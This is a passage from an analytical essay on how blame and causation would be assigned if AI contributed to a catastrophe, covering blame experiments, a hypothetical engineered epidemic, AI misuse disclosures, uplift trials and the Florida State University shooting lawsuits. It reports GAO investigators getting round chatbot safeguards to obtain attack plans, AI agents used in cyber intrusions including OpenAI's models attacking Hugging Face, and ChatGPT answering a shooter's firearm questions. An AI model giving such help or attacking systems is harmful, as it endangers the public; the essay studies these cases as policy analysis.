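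The attackers chose to release the pathogen and wanted an epidemic. The developer chose to release its product, but that decision was only distantly connected to the pathogen's release and the developer did not want an epidemic, so its blame would depend mostly on what it foresaw. The chatbot did not release the pathogen, and it is unclear whether it wanted or foresaw anything.

Alicke also argued that people who already feel hostile towards someone exaggerate that person's control to justify blaming them. If he is right, the public's judgments of cause and blame are hard to separate, and people who distrust AI companies would find more evidence of causation in the same transcripts. Icard and colleagues object that this cannot easily explain their reversal, in which the person who broke a rule got a lower causal rating than the person who kept it. But they accept that both processes may occur.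 In their one story with a good outcome, breaking a rule raised the causal rating less, perhaps because participants were reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with something good.

### Experiments on humans and machines

Studies of car crashes seem to disagree about whether people blame human or machine drivers more. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* summarises a study of almost 5,000 people, who blamed human drivers more than intelligent cars when both had made mistakes. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants blamed machine drivers more than human ones for the same errors.

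The studies' designs may explain the difference. In the larger study, a human and a machine shared control of one car, so participants compared them directly. In the smaller study, each participant read about only one kind of driver. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, which concerns blame for owners and their property, warns that people may judge parties differently when they see them together. A hybrid catastrophe involves both humans and machines, so the larger study is probably the better guide. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham) also examined humans and machines that contributed independently to a harm. Across three studies with 628 participants, blame depended on which party, human or machine, had violated a norm, and blaming one lowered the blame on the other.

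*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2025) compared harms by human drivers and soldiers with identical harms by autonomous vehicles and robot soldiers. Participants blamed a person who drove or fought more than one who had handed the task to a machine. They put more blame on the manufacturer and the technology company's executives when the human was less involved or knew less about the programming that led to the harm. The pattern was the same whether participants rated each party separately or divided a fixed total of blame among them.

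In *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019), participants judged a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system that had to either launch a missile at a terrorist compound, at the risk of killing a child, or cancel the strike. Participants held humans and machines to similar standards but blamed them differently depending on the decision, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify his actions. People may not extend that justification to an AI system they see as having no superior.

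#### An AI agent that robs a bank

Carro and Lagnado ran five studies with British and American participants on a case closer to current AI, in which a user gives an AI system an instruction and the system hacks into bank accounts. In the second study, with just over 50 people in each group, they varied how much the system decided for itself and asked for ratings from 0 to 100.

| Who decided what | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI system | Size of the difference (d) |
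|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the system to hack banks | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| The user asked for money, and the system chose hacking | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| The system chose both the goal and the means | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |

The last column gives each difference in standard deviations. The first is large and the others are moderate. Participants blamed whoever had chosen the crime. Blame changed little when the system had also chosen the goal, which is surprising because in that version it was seeking power for itself.

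In the first version, participants thought the theft would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI system, but they gave the user nearly twice as much blame. If the public reasons like this, proof that the epidemic could not have happened without the chatbot would not be enough to make people blame it as much as the attackers.

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI system asked a human for money and the human chose to hack. Blame on the human averaged 94, compared with 74 for an AI system that made the same choice. The comparison is between separate groups, but it suggests that people hold a human more responsible for the same decision, perhaps because they think a human is freer to refuse.

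A fourth study, with about 160 people, added the AI system's developer to the scenario. In one version, the developer knew from its tests that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it never ran the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally causal and blameworthy in both. When a malicious user ordered the hack, they blamed the user most but thought the developer was best placed to foresee the hack. Compared with the earlier study, adding the developer lowered the user's ratings and left the AI system's largely unchanged.

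This result is relevant to the epidemic, where the prosecution of the attackers and a lawsuit against the developer would happen at the same time. Defence lawyers might find the company's test results useful. But the effect was weaker when the user had ordered the crime, and four people who set out to cause mass death would probably benefit even less.

In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. When the system had chosen the crime, blame on the user fell from 50 to 28. An inquiry that describes an AI system component by component might therefore shift attention away from the people who used it, even if it adds no new facts about them.

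#### Mock jurors

Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American participants to act as jurors and divide fault by percentage among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer. The deployer is the company that offers the system to the public, whether or not it also developed it. Each participant read two of four cases of unintended harm: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data.

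Of the 190 participants whose answers passed a check in both cases they judged, 36% gave the AI system some fault in at least one. Participants faulted the AI in nearly 40% of judgements about the manuscript and data cases, where the company had also contributed to the harm, and in 16% or fewer of judgements about the other two cases. This gives some reason to doubt that people blame a machine mainly when they cannot find a company to blame. The fault participants assigned was at most weakly related to how much they attributed planning or feeling to the AI systems they used themselves.

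The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. One participant had first given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. If the company answered for its product and took on the AI system's 15%, its share would rise to 55%. The participant instead lowered the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

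In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI system, participants moved some of its fault to the victim or the user. That figure overstates the tendency to spare the company, because a participant who scales up all the remaining shares in proportion also adds to the victim's and the user's. Allowing for this, the figure falls to 27%. Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human absorbs the blame for a machine's failure, describes a similar pattern.

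The experiment also tested Bertram Malle and colleagues' path model of blame, in which blame for an unintended harm depends on whether a party had a duty to prevent it and was able to. When participants ranked one party above another on duty and ability, they gave the higher-ranked party at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault at random. Under this model, the laboratory regulator in the epidemic is a serious candidate for blame, because the law required it to inspect and it could have sent an inspector.

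### Does blaming the machine protect its makers?

Critics have long objected that blaming a machine is scapegoating, because it draws attention away from the people who designed, sold and used it. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) illustrates the worry with a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families of dead patients allege that an algorithm, nH Predict, denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew 90% of the algorithm's denials were wrong but counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that humans made the decisions, using the tool only as a guide. If the public blamed only the algorithm, nobody at UnitedHealth would have to explain why the company kept using it.

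The evidence is divided. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, participants in the United States, Japan and Germany judged a military case involving an autonomous weapon. They blamed the robot, and they blamed humans higher up the chain of command less when those humans had worked with the robot rather than with another human. The total blame on the team did not differ significantly between the two cases, which suggests that the robot received blame that would otherwise have gone to people.

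*Hazardous machinery* found that people blamed machines more when the text called them "autonomous robots", and blamed a sophisticated military robot more than a simple one. But they blamed the humans responsible for the robots' safe operation about as much regardless of the label or the robot's sophistication.

The results may be compatible, because commanders who delegate a task can say that the machine chose the act, while people whose job is to keep a machine safe cannot easily use that excuse. How much the public blames a developer would then depend on whether it thinks the developer still has a duty once its product is on the market. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) argues that AI companies do have such a duty, because they keep some control over chatbots after release and can monitor how people use them. That argument is strong for a model that the company hosts but much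 weaker for one that the attackers downloaded.

Killoran and Park accept that an AI system cannot be responsible, since it cannot understand what it did or make amends. But they think the scapegoating theory dismisses blame too quickly. They argue that it implies people are irrational for reacting to systems that really are opaque and unpredictable, leaves out blame's role as a sign of broken trust, and gives institutions no guidance on how to respond. They propose treating public blame as evidence about what failed, and divide it into three kinds.

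| Kind of blame | Typical complaint | What it suggests went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Nobody understands how the system reached its result | Too little transparency or explanation |
| Diminished control | The system overruled people or left them unable to intervene | Too much authority given to the system |
| Condemnation | The system did something it should never do | Design, training or deployment that allowed a serious breach of norms |

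In the epidemic, relatives who said the chatbot should never have answered would be condemning it, which would give investigators a reason to examine the developer's safeguards. Relatives who said nobody could explain why it had answered would give investigators a reason to ask for its records. Diminished control fits this case poorly because the attackers chose to ask the chatbot. It would better fit a case in which air traffic controllers could not override a routing tool.

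This is a useful way to read complaints, but Killoran and Park's article is an opinion piece without new data, and its proposal depends on someone turning the complaints into questions for the right company or agency. The mock jurors give some reason for caution, since many of them moved part of the AI system's fault to the victim or the user. Blaming a machine may therefore benefit the company unless an inquiry has the power to follow up on that blame, in which case it may help the inquiry.

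People do sometimes blame the company. Research Live's *Brands deemed 'most to blame' for chatbot errors, study suggests* reports a YouGov survey of 18,000 consumers in 17 markets, in which 54% held the company using a chatbot responsible for the chatbot's accuracy, 26% the developer and 3% the customer. But the survey was about ordinary customer service, so its results may not apply when a user is trying to kill people.

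### From short stories to mass casualties

None of these experiments asked about an event on the scale of the epidemic. The harms were mostly stolen money, lost files, car crashes and small numbers of deaths. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked participants to rank the responsibility of user, developer and AI system for a disinformation campaign that misleads large numbers of people, but it too described the harm in only a sentence. Someone who feels nothing for an invented bank customer may assign blame very differently after a relative has died.

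Vignettes also give participants the facts. Carro and Lagnado stated each party's contribution explicitly so that participants would not doubt it. After a real catastrophe, people would learn the facts over months, from sources with an interest in the outcome, and many would never accept them. The researchers also note that their British and American participants reported what they thought, which may differ from how people act.

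Experimenters usually choose which parties participants can blame. Participants in the bank studies could not blame a regulator because the stories did not mention one, and adding a single party changed how they rated the others. In public life, officials, lawyers and journalists decide which parties are considered, partly through the causal stories that Stone describes.

Participants rated each party on its own scale, so they could give both the attacker and the developer a high score, and often did. A headline has room for only one or two causes. A modest difference in average ratings could therefore become a large difference in coverage, or none at all if the lower-rated party is more newsworthy.

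People blame a human who deliberately chose the harm more than the machine that helped, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to catastrophes. It fits the older research on voluntary acts, the difference in the bank study was large, and greater harm seems unlikely to make people more forgiving of someone who intended it. It should hold for the epidemic and for shootings such as those at Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge. How people divide the remaining blame between the developer and its product is much less certain, because it changed with the wording of the stories and with which parties the experimenters included.

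## When the rival cause is a pathogen: what the evidence could show

Before investigators could call a real epidemic an AI disaster with any confidence, they would have to establish several facts, one by one.

| What investigators must show | Who would hold the evidence | Likely time | How the proof can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody released the pathogen | Hospitals, health agencies, intelligence services | Weeks to years | The outbreak looks natural, or a government hides what it knows |
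| Somebody altered it first | Laboratories that read its genome | Days to months | The attackers used a natural strain, or the alteration is ambiguous |
| Particular people did it | Police, and the laboratory the pathogen came from | Months to years | Police suspect the wrong person, or the culprit dies |
| They used an AI system | The developer, and whoever has the attackers' computers | Days, if records exist | Nobody kept the records, or the developer stays silent |
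| The system made a difference | Researchers who run trials, and readers of the chat records | Months to years | Nobody knows how the attackers would have done without it |

The times are approximate, and the order can change. A developer that noticed an incriminating conversation in the first week might lead the police to the attackers before doctors had ruled out a natural outbreak. But investigators would usually start with sick patients and work towards the computer. If they had an 80% chance of establishing each of the five links, given the ones before it, they would establish all five only about a third of the time.

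### Tracing an outbreak to the people behind it

In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, hoping to keep local people from voting in an election. More than 700 people fell ill. Health officials suspected poor hygiene among the restaurant workers. They learned that the contamination was deliberate about a year later, after the commune's leader accused some of his followers and investigators found a matching strain in the commune's laboratory.

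Governments can delay the finding for much longer. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's role. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, although few outbreaks have received more study.

Evidence that the pathogen was altered would help rule out a natural outbreak, but a lack of such evidence would not clear anyone, because the four attackers in the hypothetical epidemic stole their starting material and may not have needed to change it. In that case, a match between the epidemic strain and the laboratory's collection would be better evidence than any sign of engineering, provided the laboratory had kept good records, which is less likely after three years without an inspection. But investigators could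 not tell from the genome whether the person who worked with the pathogen had consulted a chatbot.

Investigators often narrow the list of suspects by asking who had the skill. AI may make that inference less reliable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its investigators can no longer judge who is behind a cyberattack by its sophistication, because lone operators now run campaigns that used to take a skilled team. It is too early to say the same of biology, where novices still have to do the lab work by hand. But if chatbots did close the gap between novices and experts, police who looked only for trained virologists would miss the four attackers.

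### Finding the conversations

Proof that the attackers used AI could come from their computers or the developer's servers. Police can search the computers only once they have suspects, whereas the developer can search its records at any time. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* quotes Anthropic's prediction that AI providers will keep gaining a view of threats that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". American legislators seem to agree that the government knows too little. In March 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to find out how AI had changed what terrorists can do and how federal agencies work with technology companies to detect it.

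Five cases that Anthropic described in September 2026 give some idea of what a developer can learn from its records. In each, the company had banned scientists whose work with Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. One scientist had asked for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Another was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. According to an NBC report relayed by Common Dreams, Anthropic suspected in each case that the researchers had ties to a government or military in a country it does not serve, had deliberately hidden who and where they were, or both.

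Anthropic had the scientists' conversations with Claude but still could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The same research might lead to a vaccine, and people who do mean harm can use that ambiguity to hide their intent. Partly because of this uncertainty, the company did not name the researchers, their institutions or their countries, as The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* explains. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it was right to ban them.

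After an epidemic, by contrast, a developer would know that somebody had intended harm but not which conversations were theirs. Anthropic found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in one 30-day period. At that rate, it would have about 280 to examine for the eight months of the attackers' project, though some would be the same work continuing from month to month. A date, a place or a suspect's name would shorten the search a great deal, so the developer might find little until the police had made progress.

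The records may also be missing. Developers delete many conversations after a set period and tend to keep the ones that their systems flag as dangerous. But a safeguard that failed to recognise and stop a dangerous conversation may also have failed to flag it, so the most important conversations may have been deleted. The attackers might have used several accounts, or products from more than one company, so that no developer saw enough to be alarmed. An account may also not belong to the person using it. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

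If the attackers had downloaded an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to run, the developer would have no record of how they used it. The police would have to find the right computer with its files intact. Otherwise, investigators might know a good deal about the pathogen and the four people but never learn that AI was involved.

A developer with the right records might still keep quiet. Disclosure would invite lawsuits from the families of the dead. Anthropic says that it shares intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate", which leaves the judgement to the company. OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but only after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. A developer whose chatbot had only given advice would face no public pressure to disclose, since nobody outside the company would know there was anything to disclose.

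### Why cyberattacks are easier to attribute

Investigators have had more success in tying AI to cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The company has since found spies, criminals and lone activists working in the same way. It also reports banning 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators found them.

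In these operations the AI system carried out the attack, so the developer's servers processed the commands as the attackers issued them. The developer could watch an operation in progress and stop it. The attackers in the epidemic would work in a laboratory, and the developer would see only their questions. Their last conversation with the AI system might take place weeks before the first patient fell ill.

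Cyberattacks also leave evidence with people who have no connection to the developer, and an attack's speed can be another clue. A patient's blood sample provides no comparable evidence. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking operator who spied on Ukrainian and European officials, partly by tampering with hotels' guest Wi-Fi. Microsoft had published its own account of that method in July. In a different case, intruders collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

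The contrast is probably less sharp than it looks, because these are the cases Anthropic caught. The company notes that anyone can download software that automates each stage of an attack, and an intruder who combined it with an open-weight model would never appear in a developer's records. Still, the victims of such an attack would have logs to examine, unlike the victims of an epidemic.

### Whether the AI made a difference

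Even if the police recovered every conversation, they would still have to ask whether the attackers would have failed without the chatbot. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when a worker who handled a chemical develops a cancer that other people get too. They cannot observe the same worker without the chemical, so they compare groups. The relative risk (RR) is the risk among people exposed to the chemical divided by the risk among people who were not. From it they calculate the probability of causation, the chance that the exposure caused a particular case:

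probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose 1,000 groups like the four attackers try to start an epidemic without AI and 20 succeed, and another 1,000 try with AI and 28 succeed. The relative risk is 1.4. Eight of the 28 successes are extra, so the chance that AI was responsible for any given one of the 28 is 8/28, or about 0.29. If 40 groups had succeeded with AI, the relative risk would be 2 and the chance would be one half. AI is more likely than not to have been responsible only when the relative risk exceeds 2. American courts have often looked for such a doubling in lawsuits over drugs and toxic chemicals.

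#### The best available trial

Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers have measured uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a task with an AI system's help, on parts of the work. The largest such trial in a physical laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with some of the chatbots' safety filters turned off.

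The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the AI group had no extra successes to attribute to AI. The relative risk is 0.79, and the formula therefore gives a negative number, which cannot be a probability.

So few participants succeeded that this result is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which is close to the doubling of risk that the formula requires. The trial could easily have missed an effect large enough to make AI the more likely explanation.

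Other results slightly favoured AI. Participants who had it did better on four of the five tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After seeing the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model combining all five tasks, which gave a relative risk of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The formula turns 1.4 into the 0.29 of the example above. The lower end of the interval implies no contribution and the upper end gives 0.62, so we cannot tell from the trial whether AI would pass the test. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, as the interval suggests, there is about one chance in eight that the true relative risk is above 2.

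#### From a laboratory task to an epidemic

It would be a mistake to say after an epidemic that there was a 29% chance AI had caused it, because the figure of 1.4 is for one task and an attack requires many. For completing the three core tasks, the same statistical model gave only 1.32, which corresponds to a probability of 24%. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for three tasks would overstate the effect, giving 2.7, which is well above the threshold.

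The trial also left out much of what attackers would have to do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and split the work into separate exercises. Their volunteers worked alone for eight weeks, whereas the four attackers had eight months and could work together. The researchers warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Newer models are more capable, and people have had more practice using them, but ordinary users face safety filters that the volunteers did not.

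The formula assumes that AI never causes anyone to fail. In the trial, however, the chatbots often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task. Suppose that in the imagined experiment AI had misled five of the 20 groups that would otherwise have succeeded. To produce the same total of 28 successes, it would have to account for 13 of them, and the probability would be 0.46 instead of 0.29. A small average benefit can therefore hide a large effect on particular people.

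The answer also depends heavily on what researchers measure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, finds little sign of uplift in early studies of attack planning, but cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biological tasks as novices with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists ratios of 2.53 and 1.70 for two 2025 Anthropic models.

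| Evidence | Ratio, AI to no AI | (Ratio − 1) / ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, three core tasks as observed | 0.79 | below zero |
| Hong and colleagues, typical task, combined estimate | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 | 0.60 |
| Novices on biological tasks at a computer | 4.16 | 0.76 |

The last three rows do not measure whether anyone completed laboratory work, so their final column only illustrates how the choice of measure could change a verdict. The victims' lawyer would choose the last row, and the developer's lawyer would choose the first. The wet-laboratory figures are closer to what the attackers had to do, but they are based on older models and very few successes.

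#### Compared with what?

A trial also needs a baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either the company's new Beam model or Kimi K3, a model already available from another developer, to plan, on paper only, how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection wanted to know how much risk releasing Beam would add when Kimi K3 was already available. It concluded that neither model gave novices material help. However, the sample was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and a comparison between two models cannot by itself show how much either helps relative to using no AI.

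Reflection's baseline is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a model, but it could produce a strange result after a catastrophe. If the attackers could have got equally good help from five chatbots, each developer could truthfully say that its own product made no difference, even though the attack might have failed without any help from AI. A court hearing a claim against one developer would need to ask what would have happened without that developer's model, while a newspaper choosing a headline would need to ask what would have happened without AI at all. The developer would have good reason to give the newspaper the answer to the court's question.

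Chat records could be better evidence than any controlled trial of whether the chatbot mattered in a particular case. If the attackers had failed for five months and then succeeded a week after the chatbot found their mistake, most people would conclude that it mattered, regardless of the average effect measured in students in Massachusetts. A trained acquaintance might have found the same mistake, but the defence would have to show that the attackers knew such a person.

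### When AI saves time

In November 2026 the GAO released the results of covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators had posed as ordinary users that spring and asked for help planning attacks. The tests concerned explosives and the electricity grid, so they are not evidence about pathogens. The investigators got round each system's safeguards and obtained usable information from it in under 12 hours. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) quotes the GAO's judgement that the details were "not novel" and many were on the internet. The GAO also judged that plans which might have taken weeks or months had taken hours.

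A test that asks whether an event would have happened anyway does not account well for time saved. If a group would have needed three more months to find the same information without AI, then AI did not make the attack possible, but it did bring the attack forward by three months. The probability of causation leaves out harms that an exposure only hastens. But during those three months the police might have noticed the group, or its members might have quarrelled and given up, and in that case the time AI saved did change whether anybody died.

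How much time AI saved is uncertain, because the GAO did not have a second team make the same plans without it. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised this objection in its reply and said the tests therefore did not measure uplift, which is correct. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) adds that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and that the GAO agreed it had run too few trials for statistical significance. The tests do establish that the safeguards of the time could fail against a determined user, which would be better evidence of fault than of cause.

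The companies' responses also suggest how a dispute over records might go. One company reviewed the more than 300 prompts the GAO had sent it and told the investigators that a third had produced harmless answers, a third had been refused, and others had led the model to steer the user towards something safer. OpenAI asked the GAO to clarify which details in the plans had come from ChatGPT. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings. The public cannot check either side, since the GAO withheld the prompts for safety reasons and did not say which system had produced which plan. The parties would probably disagree more about eight months of conversations with murderers than they did about a test that a government agency had designed and recorded.

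### Whether a pandemic would turn people against AI

Some advocates of a halt to AI development doubt that a warning shot will persuade governments, and they have set out the conditions it would have to meet. It must be likely to happen while governments still have time to act. It must horrify people, unfold quickly and go beyond what they expected. People must believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did, and respond by opposing further AI development. Finally, somebody must have a workable policy ready.

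Several of these conditions resemble Birkland's for a focusing event. The important additions are that people blame AI and that they want less of it, and the sceptics expect a pandemic to fail on these two. A pandemic would be horrifying, but it might leave governments too busy with the sick to deal with AI, while AI development went on much as before. The sceptics' main argument, however, is that the public would never learn of AI's part, because the origins of pandemics often remain in dispute, a pathogen carries no sign of AI assistance, and the records may be inaccessible.

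This argument is strong when the attackers are never caught, but weaker for the hypothetical epidemic, in which the police reach the four attackers and find the conversations. It also assumes that suspicion requires proof, yet journalists put an AI tool in the headline about the American air traffic shutdown before anyone knew the cause. People would readily suspect AI after a biological attack. In June 2026, Semafor reported, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly asked for laws to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons, and warned that AI systems outperform trained virologists on many questions. After that public warning, they would find it hard to dismiss the idea as far-fetched if an outbreak occurred.

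If people suspected that AI was involved but had no proof, a developer could deny it, and people would believe whichever side they already trusted. They might also suspect the wrong company, or suspect AI when the attackers had used none.

The sceptics also think voters might respond by wanting more AI, since companies have long promised that it will cure diseases, and doctors would use it against the epidemic itself, to design vaccines or to screen orders for synthetic DNA. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book opposing the building of superintelligence, imagines AI companies arguing after such an attack that the danger had been AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence. OpenAI made a similar argument about cyber defence after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

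But some people already want restrictions, without any pandemic. After Anthropic's September report, Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on catastrophic uses of AI such as making biological weapons. He and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator exists. In a poll by the progressive group Data for Progress, 68% of likely voters supported the proposal, according to Common Dreams. In response to the GAO's tests, in which nobody was hurt, Senator Maggie Hassan said that Congress must act now, and she plans hearings. That poll is a poor guide to what voters would want during an epidemic, when they might be waiting for an AI-designed vaccine. Still, tens of thousands of deaths probably wouldn't make these politicians less interested in restrictions if they could connect the deaths to a chatbot.

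Other writers expect less from a single shock, or think smaller ones may be enough. *Warning shots* argues that incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion, along with public statements by experts, can draw people's attention without mass death. *Preparing for a warning shot* holds that a concrete incident makes regulation easier to discuss, because governments no longer have to act on a prediction. A contributor to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects to both that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", since people can disagree about whether an incident is a warning or a minor bug. Nobody would consider a pandemic a minor bug, but people would disagree about what it was a warning about, and laboratory security would be as reasonable an answer as AI.

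### Acting before anyone knows who did it

Governments may act before the answer is known. In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The first victim died on 5 October, and three weeks later President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which among many other things made it a crime to possess dangerous biological agents without a peaceful reason. In June 2002 Congress required laboratories to register their stocks of the most dangerous agents and had the government screen the people who handled them. A 2004 law set aside $5.6 billion for vaccines and drugs against biological and other attacks.

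The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) still had no culprit in August 2002, when the attorney general publicly called the scientist Steven Hatfill a "person of interest". Hatfill was innocent, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. In August 2008 the FBI announced that the sender had been Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at an army laboratory. Ivins had killed himself the week before, so he never stood trial. In 2011 a panel of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

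Congress could act because it knew within weeks that the disease was anthrax and that somebody had sent it deliberately. The attacks of 11 September had also made almost any measure against terrorism easier to pass, so the anthrax letters are an imperfect guide to how quickly governments move. They are better evidence of what governments do with incomplete information. Before the FBI had named a suspect, Congress spent heavily on defences against biological attack, which put more scientists to work with dangerous agents. The suspect the FBI eventually named was a scientist who had spent his career in that kind of work.

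In the hypothetical epidemic, legislators might likewise have funded vaccines and laboratory security before the police searched the attackers' computers. But they would learn of the chatbot after months instead of seven years. Prosecutors would also have living defendants, unlike the FBI in 2008, and the trial would make the defendants' conversations with the chatbot public.

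## When there is a human attacker: the shootings at Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge

People can disagree about what sort of problem a shooting is even when everybody knows who fired the shots. On 20 April 1999, two students at Columbine High School in Colorado killed 12 other students and a teacher, and then themselves. *Guns, Hollywood, and School Safety* (Lawrence and Birkland, 2004) examines which aspects of the shooting got attention in news coverage and which got attention in legislative activity in Congress.

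Journalists and legislators both concentrated on gun control but otherwise defined the problem differently. Journalists gave more attention to popular culture, such as violent films and video games, while Congress gave more to safety in schools. One likely reason is that legislators look for something they can change. Congress can pay for school guards, but the First Amendment, which protects free speech, gives it little power over what studios put in films.

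A follow-up study, *Media framing and policy change after Columbine* (2009), found that Columbine had received more coverage and raised more issues than any other episode of school violence, but had a limited effect on public opinion and policy. In May 1999 the Senate voted to require background checks on more sales at gun shows, with the vice-president breaking a tie, but the measure never became law.

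Nobody doubted that the two students were guilty, so people argued about what else to blame. Since then, the shootings at Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge have led people to ask whether a chatbot was also to blame.

### Florida State University

On 17 April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales, who both worked in campus dining, and wounded six other people. Police arrested Phoenix Ikner, an FSU student, who has pleaded not guilty to murder and attempted murder. OpenAI says it learned of the attack in late April, found a ChatGPT account it believed to be his, and gave the information to the police.

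The conversations became public only in the spring of 2026. A Mother Jones reporter later went through the full history, which included more than 6,600 messages Ikner had sent ChatGPT in 12 months. He used it for coursework and to discuss video games, sport and religion. But in dozens of conversations he came across as lonely, suicidal or preoccupied with extremist violence. ChatGPT answered his despair with sympathy and suggested crisis hotlines. On the morning of the attack he asked it about firearms and earlier mass shootings, and it answered each time.

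In early April 2026, after the release of some of these records, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI. According to WPTV, he cited national security and child protection as well as the shooting. On 21 April, after prosecutors had read the chat logs, he opened a criminal investigation. The Florida Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), quoted him as saying "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

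Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court on 10 May. EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026) describes her 76-page complaint as probably the first suit over the shooting. She claims negligence, battery and wrongful death (Engadget, *OpenAI sued by spouse of FSU shooting victim*). In August, a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Other families and survivors have also brought suits.

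Meanwhile, Uthmeier had filed his own civil case on 1 June under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. In it, the Florida Attorney General's Office lists mass shootings alongside suicides, professionals' public humiliation and children's addiction to chatbots. Uthmeier has therefore treated the shooting both as a possible murder by ChatGPT's maker and as one of several harms from a badly advertised product. In September, he asked the court in the civil case to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails. The headline of the News Service of Florida's report, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026), left out the condition about guardrails.

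Neither the families nor the state had a result by late November 2026. On 25 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the amended versions of several suits. Ikner's trial has been moved from October 2026 to 8 June 2027, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty.

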